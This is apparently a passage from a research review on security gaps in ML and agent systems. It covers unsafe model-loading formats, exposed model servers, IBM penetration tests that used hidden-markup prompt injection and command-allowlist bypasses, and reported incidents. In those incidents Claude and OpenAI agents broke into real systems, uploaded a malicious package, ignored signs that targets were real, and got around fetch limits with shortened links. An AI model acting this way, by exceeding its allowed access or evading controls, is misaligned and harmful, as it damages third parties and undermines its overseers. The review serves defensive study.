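People can also trust a safer file format too much. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how five ML frameworks and five model-sharing sites handle files from untrusted sources. It distinguishes code-based formats such as pickle, which store program objects directly, from data-based formats, which describe the model in structured text or similar data. A data-based format can still be unsafe if it can describe a complete model, because the framework has to turn that description back into working code.

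The team looked closely at two tools whose data-based formats are promoted as secure. Keras, a framework for neural networks, has a setting called safe mode. Skops, a tool for saving models made with the scikit-learn library, lists any unfamiliar components for the user to approve before loading.

By reading the source code, the team found six flaws, three in each tool, that let a malicious file run code despite these protections. Keras did not adequately check which functions a file could name. After its developers tightened the check, the team found that a file could use Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off. Keras also ignored safe mode, without warning, when it loaded models in an older format. Two of the Skops flaws arose because Skops checked one thing and ran another. The third was in a feature for documenting models, which silently switched to an unrestricted loader for some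 files. The developers have since released fixes for all six.

The flaw involving older Keras files led to a disagreement over what safe mode was for. Google's open-source security team, which handles reports for Keras, declined to fix the flaw and wrote that it would no longer treat safe mode "as a security boundary", but added that the Keras team might disagree. The Keras team did disagree, and fixed the flaw. The security staff and the developers of the same software therefore had different views of what protection safe mode was meant to provide, and users could not have known this from the word "safe".

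Digregorio and colleagues then uploaded their six test files to Hugging Face, with its permission, to see whether its scanners would catch them. The site labelled three "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The sixth never received a final label because a scanner did not finish. Both files labelled "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. The scanners also flagged harmless Keras models that contained a component capable of holding code. These errors make counts of malicious models hard to interpret. By April 2025 one scanning company, Protect AI, had reported unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, some of which were presumably false alarms. A separate study that monitored the site for three months found 91 malicious models.

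Finally, the team surveyed 62 people and analysed the answers of the 53 who had shared or loaded models. Participants saw short pieces of code that loaded a shared model with the protective setting on or off, and rated their comfort from 1 to 10.

| | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Keras safe mode: average comfort | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Keras safe mode: worried about hidden code | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
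| PyTorch restricted loading: average comfort | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| PyTorch restricted loading: worried about hidden code | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Some of this relief was justified, since safe mode blocks the best-known attack on Keras users. But comfort rose three times as much for Keras as for PyTorch, even though PyTorch's setting permits much less. The word "safe" may partly explain the difference. However, only the PyTorch question mentioned that the user would have to get the model's code separately, which may have worried people.

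The survey also provides some evidence on how the two professions differ. Four of the nine participants who worked mainly in cybersecurity still worried about hidden code with safe mode on, compared with four of the other 44. If the two groups were equally likely to worry, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2 percent of the time. The sample included only nine security specialists, which is very few, and the survey did not set out to test this comparison. Still, the result fits the idea that a security engineer would have questioned a label that an ML developer accepted.

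### Open-source agents and applications

*Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (2025), from Fudan University, analyses 221 real vulnerabilities in applications built around language-model agents. It sorts them into 14 types with 15 root causes across seven components, so fixing the prompt alone wouldn't secure an agent. The study also examines how developers responded to the vulnerabilities and how well their fixes worked, and it describes some of the trade-offs as "inevitable". For instance, an agent that can run any command is useful partly because it can handle requests nobody foresaw, and restricting its commands makes it less useful. A developer may therefore understand a flaw and still hesitate to remove it.

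Some applications lack a security control because they were designed without it. *Rising Fast, Prone to Risk*, by Gomez-Rangel, Vazquez and colleagues, examines 89 open-source applications that depend on a language model, each with more than 1,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. All 89 can serve a single user, and 52 cannot serve more than one. Only 16 let a team share the application with different permissions for different roles, and only one offers two-factor login.

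A program that runs on its owner's laptop may not need a login, but the lack of one becomes a problem when someone moves the program to a shared server. 22 of the applications come in a package that makes this move easy. At the retailer, a data scientist might try out a document-search tool on a laptop, then put it on a company server so that colleagues can use it. The original programmer's decision to leave out a login was reasonable for one user, but the data scientist may not realise that the shared tool needs one.

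*Security in the Wild*, by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, examines 50 published security advisories issued up to June 2025, 21 for applications and 29 for frameworks that run language models on a company's own machines. The applications mostly had ordinary web flaws. Six let an attacker make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chose, and five let an attacker plant a script that ran in another user's browser. The frameworks had more crashes, memory errors and unsafe loading of files. Web security engineers would recognise most of the application flaws immediately, so their reviews might have caught many of them. But advisories mainly record flaws that a maintainer can patch, so they probably leave out a good deal of prompt injection.

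Among patched flaws, the median time from the first affected release to the repaired one was 41 days for applications and 398.5 days for frameworks. This includes any time before the maintainers knew of the flaw. When an advisory did not specify when the flaw first appeared, the researchers assumed that it had been there since the project's first release. They did this for 14 of the 29 framework flaws but only 5 of the 17 application flaws, so the assumption probably exaggerates the difference. One framework, vLLM, accounts for 18 of the 50 advisories, which may reflect closer scrutiny rather than worse security.

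### Exposed model servers

A company that runs a language model on its own machines needs to control who can send it requests. Several groups have searched the internet for model servers that anyone can reach, and their totals differ greatly because they searched in different ways.

In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for the page titles and port numbers typical of 15 programs. *Ollama Drama*, by Censys, which maps the internet, counts the servers running Ollama on a single day in about September 2025. Ollama is a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware. Censys then worked with SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, on *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, which counts every Ollama server seen over 293 days. The security company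 Intruder searched public logs of web certificates for addresses beginning with words such as "ai" or "llm". Marr describes the results in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, and The Hacker News (2026) published them in May.

| Scan | Period | Servers found | Share that answered without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | 155,423 running Ollama | 80% of 384 sampled |
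| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | 37,242 running Open WebUI | 0.5% of 381 sampled |
| Censys | One day, about September 2025 | 21,100 running Ollama | Not given |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 running Ollama | Not given |
| Marr | Spring 2026 | Over 5,200 running Ollama | About 31% |
| Marr | Spring 2026 | Over 12,000 running Open WebUI | 0.2% |

The count over 293 days is eight times the count for a single day, mostly because servers come and go. SentinelLABS saw 36 percent of the servers only once, while 13 percent accounted for about three-quarters of all sightings. An attacker looking for a machine to misuse would care mainly about that 13 percent. Raw totals can also count one machine many times. Across all 15 programs, Hou and colleagues found 320,102 services, but 6,206 of them shared one domain name and ran on two internet addresses.

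The two figures for Ollama servers without a login, 80 and 31 percent, differ partly because the studies used different tests. Hou and colleagues counted any server that answered at least one standard request, such as a request to list its models. Only 57 percent answered requests to generate text, which is closer to Intruder's test of sending the word "Hello". The servers Intruder tested also had names and certificates, so their owners may have set them up more carefully.

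Both scans found a very large difference between Ollama and Open WebUI, a program that puts a chat page in front of a model. People often install the two together, so their users probably have similar knowledge of security, and the difference more likely comes from the software. Ollama comes without a login. SentinelLABS says it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on until someone changes a setting, but Hou and colleagues describe it as open to the internet by default. If SentinelLABS is right, changing that one setting for convenience is enough to expose the whole service.

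Marr reports that several of the projects Intruder examined had no authentication after a fresh installation, and concludes that AI infrastructure is worse on average than any other software the company has investigated. Intruder sells scanning services and did not publish comparable figures for other software, so the ranking is only an impression. Anyone can check for the missing authentication by installing the programs.

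Agents also need servers that connect them to tools such as the retailer's refund service. Many of these servers use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that registries list more than 21,000 MCP servers that anyone can reach. It also describes an earlier study that examined 67,057 registry entries without contacting a live server. Such a study can find a dangerous function in the code, but only a test of the running server can show whether a login protects it.

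### The Ray dispute

Ray is open-source software that spreads a computing job, such as training a model, over many machines. It is designed to run code that users send it, but for years it didn't check who was sending the code. Anyscale, the company that makes Ray, expected customers to run it only on private networks.

In August 2023 the security company Bishop Fox (2023) reported Ray's missing authentication to Anyscale and rated it critical. Anyone who could reach a Ray cluster could take control of every machine in it, and in a typical cloud installation might also steal the customer's cloud credentials. Another researcher had submitted similar reports to a bug-reporting platform, which closed them because Anyscale considered the behaviour part of the design.

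Anyscale replied on 30 November in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed four other reported flaws, but wrote that the lack of authentication was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". It argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so the protection has to be outside the cluster, in the network. It also argued that a login might give users a "facade of security" and lead them to neglect protecting the network. Anyscale still promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

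Both sides gave users nearly the same advice, to keep Ray off the internet, but they disagreed about who was at fault when users didn't follow it. The US government's vulnerability database lists the flaw as CVE-2023-48022. The entry is still marked "Disputed" and includes Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant.

Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* dates the first attacks on Ray clusters to September 2023, a month after Bishop Fox's report. In March 2024 the security company Oligo told Anyscale that it had evidence of attacks on exposed clusters. Oligo also said in a statement to TechTarget that it had seen the same techniques in several environments. In *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, Anyscale called such clusters "misconfigured" and released a tool that lets users check whether theirs can be reached from outside.

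A second wave came in 2025. Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) describes malicious software that spread by itself between exposed clusters and mined cryptocurrency on them. The code-hosting site GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, but they moved to GitHub and were still active five days later. FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) reports more than 230,000 exposed clusters. Hou and colleagues found only 365 servers in April, but they used page title and port to search for Ray Serve, a component that answers queries.

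By late November 2025, Ray had an optional login in version 2.52. A security company promptly registered a new vulnerability because the login was off by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that the organisation that manages such entries rejected it within a week, saying it wasn't a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model", so the decision depended partly on what Ray's makers had said the software was for.

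Anyscale has since changed the default. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on for single-machine clusters, although one common way of starting a cluster still only prints a warning if the user hasn't created a token (a kind of shared password). Version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters.

Anyscale's fear of false confidence was reasonable, and the survey on Keras's safe mode gives it some support. Ray's login also has weaknesses, since the token never expires and is sent unencrypted unless the user adds encryption. But the attacks depended on clusters that accepted jobs from anyone, so even a simple login would probably have stopped most of the attacks. For more than two years, users who misunderstood the network advice had no second layer of protection.

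Anyscale knew about the missing control, had discussed it with security researchers and had published its reasons for leaving it out, so lack of knowledge on its side can't explain the delay. Responsibility for the protection remained unsettled. Anyscale left it to its customers, but the ML engineer who starts a cluster at a customer's company may not be the person who controls the network.

### What a scan can miss

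Public code and public servers are a skewed sample of AI systems. Many popular open-source applications began as personal projects, and a bank's internal agent will not appear on GitHub. SentinelLABS found that 56 percent of the Ollama servers it studied were on the kind of network that home internet providers run, and it couldn't classify the network of almost a fifth. An open server on a hobbyist's computer is a problem for its owner but is unrelated to any gap between ML developers and security engineers. Nearly half of all the servers offered a model that can call tools, but tools may not have been connected to those models.

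Scans also miss some servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) relied on two search engines and states that it may have missed servers behind firewalls or on private networks. The owners of those servers are the most likely to have followed security advice. A finding that 31 percent of reachable servers lack a login therefore can't be generalized to all servers.

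Some exposed servers are decoys. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* describes decoys that imitated Ollama and similar programs between February and June 2026 and recorded tens of thousands of probes from hundreds of addresses. A scan that does not recognise a decoy will count it as a server that a company carelessly exposed. Other exposed servers may be test systems that hold nothing of value.

Even when an exposed server does belong to a company, a scan can't show why it was exposed. Suppose a scan finds the retailer's Ray cluster, which the ML engineer uses to retrain the fraud classifier. The scan would record the same open port in each of three cases. The engineer may never have read the warning about networks. The engineer may have asked for a private network, waited three weeks and then opened the cluster to the internet to meet a deadline. Or a security engineer may have approved the connection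 without knowing that Ray runs any code it receives.

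## Penetration tests and security incidents

Someone who finds the retailer's open Ray cluster with a scan can't ask the ML engineer why it is open, but a penetration tester often can. In a penetration test, a company authorises someone to try to break into a system and find its weaknesses, and the testers usually discuss the results with the people who built it. Companies that suffer a security incident sometimes publicly explain why a weakness existed. Such cases can link a missing control to an assumption the team made, but they are few and not typical.

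### Tests of two commercial agent products

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. Most earlier research examined open-source agents, whose developers may have no security colleagues. The IBM team tested two proprietary products, which companies usually hold to stricter coding standards and security reviews, so it had some reason to expect fewer or subtler flaws.

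One product was an assistant that helps programmers fix bugs in code stored on GitHub. Bug reports there appear as "issues" that others can comment on. The assistant starts work when a programmer in charge of the code tags an issue. One or more agents read the issue, the comments and a copy of the code, then suggest where the bug is. A majority vote or a language model picks the best suggestion. If the programmer also wants a fix, further agents write one, which the programmer can review before accepting.

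The testers considered two kinds of attacker, one who could only read the code and report bugs, as almost anyone can on a public project, and one who could also change the code. Having the product's source code and a diagram of its infrastructure sped up their work, but they believe a determined outsider could have worked out much the same by trial and error.

The agents compared each bug report with the code, and when the two disagreed, they often treated the report as correct. An attacker could therefore invent an error message and lead the assistant to recommend a harmful fix. The assistant also posted detailed feedback after failed attacks, so attackers could practise on their own projects before attacking a valuable one.

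The programmer's review was meant to catch bad repairs and suspicious requests. However, GitHub shows issues as formatted text, and the testers hid instructions in markup that the page does not display. The programmer saw an ordinary bug report, while the agents received the raw text, including the instructions.

The agents could also run a limited set of commands on their host machine. The developers had chosen the permitted commands from those the agents often used in benchmark tests, leaving out any they considered dangerous. Some of the permitted commands had little-known features that can start other programs, and the testers used these to run arbitrary code. They then connected the machine to their own server. The machine was poorly isolated, so they could use it to reach internal cloud storage that held copies of the projects that used the assistant.

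A list of commands taken from benchmark runs shows what the agents need to score well. It doesn't show what an attacker could do with each command, which a security engineer would probably have asked first. Eykholt and colleagues do not report whether a security engineer reviewed the list.

The other product was a platform on which users build chat agents from ready-made tools and publish them at a public web address. Two of its features, a Python interpreter and a builder for custom tools, ran code on the company's own machines. When the testers asked an agent for code that would connect to an outside server, the language model generated a warning that the code might be unsafe, but still wrote and ran it. The tool builder had a debugging screen where users could run their code without going through the model, so safety training in the model could not have prevented this.

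The platform was meant to run users' code, as Ray is. The failure was in the container, the supposedly isolated space where the code ran. It did not restrict outgoing connections, and it filtered few of the requests that programs made to the operating system. The testers also found security certificates and the addresses of internal services inside it. Files remained between sessions, so one user could have read another's.

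### What the developers had relied on

After the tests, Eykholt and colleagues asked the development teams what protection they had in place beforehand. The answers are more useful here than the flaws because they show what each team had been relying on.

The code assistant's developers had relied on the user's approval, reasoning that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But a programmer who attaches a tag is asking for help with a bug, and can hardly consent to instructions that the page does not display. Their view also puts the blame on the user, who has supposedly accepted any damage in advance. By the same reasoning, a customer-service manager who switches on the retailer's refund agent would have approved every refund it makes.

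They had also relied on pattern matching, which compares each command's text with lists of allowed and forbidden commands. A command that matched the allowed list skipped the forbidden-list check, so someone could get a forbidden command through by attaching it to an allowed one. A reviewer could have found this mistake without knowing about prompt injection.

The assumption about monitoring is the most relevant to the gap between teams. The developers thought the existing cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it had already hosted other applications. It did include logging and monitoring, but the monitoring did not flag the agent's actions, which came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address.

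The data scientist in banking Mink and colleagues interviewed trusted an isolated security team in much the same way. The code assistant's developers had better grounds for their trust, since the monitoring had presumably been adequate for earlier applications. The people who ran the monitoring needed to know that a service inside the network now acted on bug reports from strangers before they could adapt to it, so either the developers had to tell them or they had to ask. The monitoring staff's account is missing. They may have known about the change and put off the work, in which case better communication would not have helped.

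The agent-building platform had few restrictions because its makers thought of it as a playground and expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent to serious use. Users could have made their agents more careful, but they could not have repaired the container, because it belonged to the platform.

Eykholt and colleagues argue that the problem is a lack of knowledge, because agents can now be attacked in more ways than a typical developer understands. The command list fits that explanation, but the monitoring looks more like failed communication, and the playground like a gap in responsibility. At least one weakness seems to have been a choice. The logs did not always include the agents' intermediate steps, and blocking an agent's action before it happened was uncommon because it would have hindered performance.

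The developers gave these explanations just after their products had failed a test, and an oversight is easier to admit than a decision to skip a control before a deadline. The testers summarise each explanation in a few sentences and do not say why they chose these two products from the many they test.

The team also examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as its code stood in February 2026, to see whether agents had since become safer. OpenClaw's developers had added several layers of protection, including lists of who may contact the assistant and isolated containers for its tools. However, by default its main session ran outside any sandbox, usually with all of its user's permissions. In theory, planted text could get the assistant to rewrite its own settings and switch off its protections. The developers knew about this kind of risk, but much of the assistant's usefulness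 comes from being able to do whatever its user can do.

### Open storage and a tampered package

Many security incidents at AI companies involve no attack on a model. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that anyone on the internet could read or alter without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. The public evidence does not establish why the database had no login.

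An older case at Microsoft is better documented. In 2020 its AI researchers published a link on GitHub so that others could download some image classifiers. The link gave access to an entire storage account instead of only those files. The account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers, and visitors could change files as well as read them. Wiz discovered this in June 2023.

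The classifiers had been through adversarial training, so the researchers knew a great deal about attacks on models, but they still got an ordinary access setting wrong. A course on evasion would not have prevented the mistake. Microsoft later disclosed that its scanner for leaked credentials had found the link, but that the finding was marked as a false alarm. This detective control failed at the point where someone had to act on the alert. Microsoft did not say whether anyone had asked the researchers about the link, which would probably have resolved the question in a few minutes.

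Attackers can also reach ML developers through the software they install. In December 2024 attackers tampered with Ultralytics, a popular Python package for detecting objects in images. They exploited a weakness in the automated process that builds each release and added a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. The maintainers removed two bad releases, but two more appeared within days, apparently because an old access token still worked.

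The early bad releases came out of the project's own release process, so they would have passed an authenticity check. The missing controls were a better-protected build process and revoking old tokens promptly, both of which a security engineer at any software company would recognise. The Python Package Index, the public registry that distributed the package, published a technical analysis of what the attackers did, but it does not cover how the company divided its security work.

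### Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then accessed live systems at Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model had broken into real systems in six of 141,006 test runs, affecting three organisations.

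In each run, a model had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, the security-testing company that helped produce *AI Security Priorities*, built the environment. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, and for most of each run they treated the real machines they reached as part of the exercise.

- One fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It carried on even after its written reasoning recognised that the system was real.
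- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the Python Package Index. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware.
- A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The missing controls were mostly ordinary. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet before an evaluation starts, monitoring the logs live, and reviewing transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. A machine with no outgoing connection could not have done any of this damage, whatever model it ran. The victims' security also had gaps. The models got in by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords and using services that had no login. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had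 noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's report attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeats this explanation. Anthropic's report also calls it a misconfiguration that neither company had been aware of. The two words suggest different causes. If there was a misunderstanding, each company may have thought the other had closed the connection, or they may never have agreed to close it. If it was only a misconfiguration, both companies wanted the connection closed and somebody got a setting wrong. Anthropic does not say what each company believed.

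The people at both companies tested security for a living, so any misunderstanding was not between ML developers and security engineers. If there was one, their shared expertise was not enough to prevent it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, admits that a company-wide effort to strengthen defences failed to cover evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The security team had started this work in April, the same month as the earliest of the intrusions. About 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy, and the company set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

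So Anthropic's security team knew about the control, valued it enough to interrupt other work, and installed it on the company's own clusters. It did not make sure that a partner's machines had the same protection, though unreleased models were running there without their usual safeguards. This is the best-documented gap in responsibility among these incidents. Anthropic maintains that its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents because they happened in someone else's environment. That is accurate for its own network, but the company had chosen to test its models in that environment, and it acknowledges that it relied on a single layer of defence.

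According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a much wider search brought the total to four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner. The problem may have been specific to that partnership, or the partner may have built most of the evaluations in which such an incident could happen. To tell which, we would need to know how many such evaluations other partners built.

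In July Anthropic thought that a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Later tests gave less reason to rely on prompt wording. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar result in a separate test, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. As with prompt injection, a control is more dependable if it works regardless of what the model does.

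### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to a website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

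Both OpenAI and Services Australia lacked controls. OpenAI's agent could reach live websites without the safeguards that its public models have, and nobody stopped it at the time. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the unauthorised access happened during "internal training and evaluation". The company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of runs. Services Australia had a public server that accepted instructions from a stranger.

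It is unclear how much of a break-in this was. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived versions of the website's code directed visitors to a service with no login. The agent may simply have gone where the site sent it, and neither side had released its logs at the time of the report. According to OpenAI's email, however, the agent also ran instructions and wrote a file. The two accounts could both be true if the unprotected service also accepted commands. Either way, the server lacked ordinary access control, which web developers needed long before language models existed.

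The documents show plenty of poor communication, nearly all of it after the breach. OpenAI took a further 29 days to report the incident, and then emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's cybersecurity staff found the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They began verifying the claim the following Monday and confirmed it the next day, with help from penetration testers. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email.

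The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the official inquiry by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks, but that these were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident. The delays are good evidence of a disconnect in the response, but neither they nor the review's findings explain why the agent was free to probe the site or why the server carried out its commands.

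OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that after the breach the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training immediately if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to (Xinhua, *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). The earlier monitoring was presumably too weak or too slow to allow this. Kwon did not say whether the staff who trained the agent had ever discussed its internet access with the security team, which found the breach only in a later review.

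### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts less serious cases into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

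Claude's use of shortened links resembles the misuse of permitted commands in IBM's test. A shortened link would have passed if the fetch tool checked only the address Claude typed and not the page it led to, but Anthropic does not describe the limit in enough detail to confirm this. In IBM's test, the agent misused a permitted command only after an attacker planted instructions. In Anthropic's report, the model got around limits while doing its own work, which a designer who planned only for outside attackers might not have anticipated.

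*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This control required no new technology, so it could have been in place much earlier. But tests without live web access are less realistic measures of how an agent behaves on the web. Anthropic had raised this conflict in July, when it called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk, so it may have allowed some of the earlier access deliberately.

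The report omits the names of the organisations and many details, partly because the organisations asked for this and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is sensible, but it also means outsiders cannot tell who at Anthropic was responsible for the limits that failed.

### The same questions for each incident

For each incident, the table shows which control was missing, whether that control was specific to ML, and whether the public evidence points to a disconnect between teams or only to an omission. The Medicare breach has two rows because two organisations lacked controls.

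| Incident | Missing or failed control | ML-specific? | Disconnect or omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open database, 2025 | A login | No | Only an omission |
| Microsoft's storage account, 2020 to 2023 | Narrow permissions on a shared link; follow-up of an alert | No | An omission; the dismissed alert may reflect a disconnect |
| Ultralytics package, 2024 | Protection of the release process; withdrawal of old tokens | No | Only an omission |
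| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, 2026 | Blocked outgoing traffic, a check that the block worked, live monitoring | No; monitoring needs adapting to agents | A disconnect with an outside partner, and a security programme that missed evaluations |
| Medicare breach, OpenAI's side, 2026 | Limits on the agent's internet use; live monitoring | No; both need adapting to agents | An omission; the documented disconnect concerns the response |
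| Medicare breach, Services Australia's side, 2026 | Access control on a public server | No | Only an omission |
| Anthropic's October report, 2026 | Enforced limits on what Claude could fetch, submit and run | No; they need adapting to agents | Only an omission, with details withheld |

None of the missing controls is ML-specific, which agrees with the control catalogues, where most measures are ordinary or adapted. Companies may still often lack ML-specific controls without this appearing in reports, because undetected attacks go unreported. Anyone who finds an open database can see that it has no password, whereas a poisoned classifier may go unnoticed.

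Only one incident has good evidence that a disconnect helped cause it, and that disconnect was between an AI developer and an outside testing company. For most of the others, the label "only an omission" is based on public evidence and may not describe what happened inside the company.

### Which cases reach the public

Outsiders found the open storage at DeepSeek and Microsoft. The 2026 intrusions came to light mainly because OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted further searches, which led to several more reports. Without those searches, the three break-ins by Claude might have stayed unknown, since the two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed them.

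Such events are also easy to miss in a company's own records. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, its chance of coming across even one of the six would have been

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04, or 4 percent.

Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A company that reviews none of its transcripts would have nothing to disclose, so it would look safer than one that reviews them and discloses what it finds.

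Testers publish selectively too. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on tests of more than 100 products at Microsoft but presents five case studies. These are teaching examples meant to help other testers concentrate on realistic harms, so they can't be used to estimate how often a control was missing or teams had failed to talk to each other.

The companies in these reports are also unusual, since most are AI developers that journalists, governments and researchers watch closely. If customers tricked the retailer's agent into issuing 40 improper refunds, the payments staff would probably record the loss as fraud, and no one would publish a report on prompt injection.

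When companies do give a cause, they have reasons to prefer some to others. A misunderstanding is awkward to admit, but a manager's decision to launch with a known weakness could also be expensive in court. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 companies have had a breach through a missing control. In 100 of them the teams misunderstood each other, and in the other 100 a manager knew the risk and accepted it. If 10 percent of the first group publish the cause but only 2 percent of the second do, readers will find ten misunderstandings and two deliberate decisions, so misunderstandings will seem to explain 83 percent of the breaches instead of half.

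Real disconnects between AI developers and security engineers can also go unreported. A security team may record which port was open without asking the ML developers what they had assumed. Even careful companies may leave out these assumptions on purpose. Anthropic followed the custom of the blameless review, which looks for faults in a process instead of in people, and approached the repairs as though it alone were responsible. The custom encourages staff to speak honestly to their colleagues, but outside readers do not learn who thought that somebody else had closed the connection.

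Incident reports also begin with a failure, so they leave out companies where ML developers and security engineers never speak but nothing has gone wrong yet, as well as companies where the two groups work closely and prevent attacks that nobody hears about. Without data on both kinds of company, nobody can calculate how much a disconnect raises the risk of a breach. Decisions by managers above both teams are even harder to find in these reports. Testers told Ren and colleagues in confidential interviews that managers had ordered them to stop testing a weather-forecasting system. In a public incident report, the missing tests would probably appear as a control that someone had forgotten.

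## Evidence on remedies

A remedy works if it makes systems harder to attack, but researchers more often measure easier things, such as whether people liked an exercise, changed their opinions or kept attending meetings. Most of the evidence also comes from ordinary software development and only partly applies to ML teams.

### Teaching developers about attacks

Besides surveying professionals, Kakkad and colleagues tested two security puzzles on students at Carnegie Mellon University. In the first, players typed example sentences into a small text classifier until it was at least 80 percent confident on six test cases. In the second, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it stopped recognising orders for a certain cookie. Fifteen students had 15 minutes for each puzzle. Twelve solved the first and none solved the second.

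After the exercise, more students than before disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more thought such puzzles were a good way to learn about machine learning. The students gave these opinions within the same hour, and the team did not check whether any of them later protected a model. The advertisement had also asked for security enthusiasts. Ten of the 15 students specialised in information security and only two in AI, so the exercise is weak evidence of how ML developers would respond.

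In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*, Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) had twelve developers use OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write the part of a web application that handles accounts, logins and permissions. The developers then took a training course and did a similar task. The course explained where in a system each kind of protection belongs and gave them a structure for writing security requirements into their prompts. Two of the researchers reviewed all 24 programs by hand.

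The number of weaknesses fell from 162 to 111, and critical ones fell from 24 to 5. After weighting by severity, nine developers improved, two stayed the same and one got worse. The improvement varied by type of weakness:

| Type of weakness | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Logins, passwords and account recovery | 47 | 26 |
| Permissions | 30 | 14 |
| Logging and exposed information | 28 | 20 |
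| Secrets and encryption | 16 | 15 |
| Resistance to overload and abuse | 13 | 15 |
| Sessions and browser protections | 8 | 8 |

The drop in critical weaknesses is large, but it is unclear how much of it came from the course, because everyone worked first without training and then with it, and no group did both sets of tasks without training. Half the developers started with one set of tasks and half with the other, which controls for one set being easier but not for people improving with practice. The average number of weaknesses per developer fell from 13.5 to 9.25. If practice alone had lowered it to 11.5, for example, the course would account for only about half of that drop.

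The reviewers were also not independent of the study, and the paper does not mention hiding from them which programs came after the training. It does not report how many of the requested features each program contained, which could matter because a program with fewer features has fewer places for weaknesses. Kharma and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order and the possible reviewer bias, and describe the result as an association.

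The permissions figure is the most encouraging for the retailer, because a rule about who may do what can go straight into a prompt. A daily refund limit is more like the protections against abuse, which did not improve. The course did not cover evasion or poisoning.

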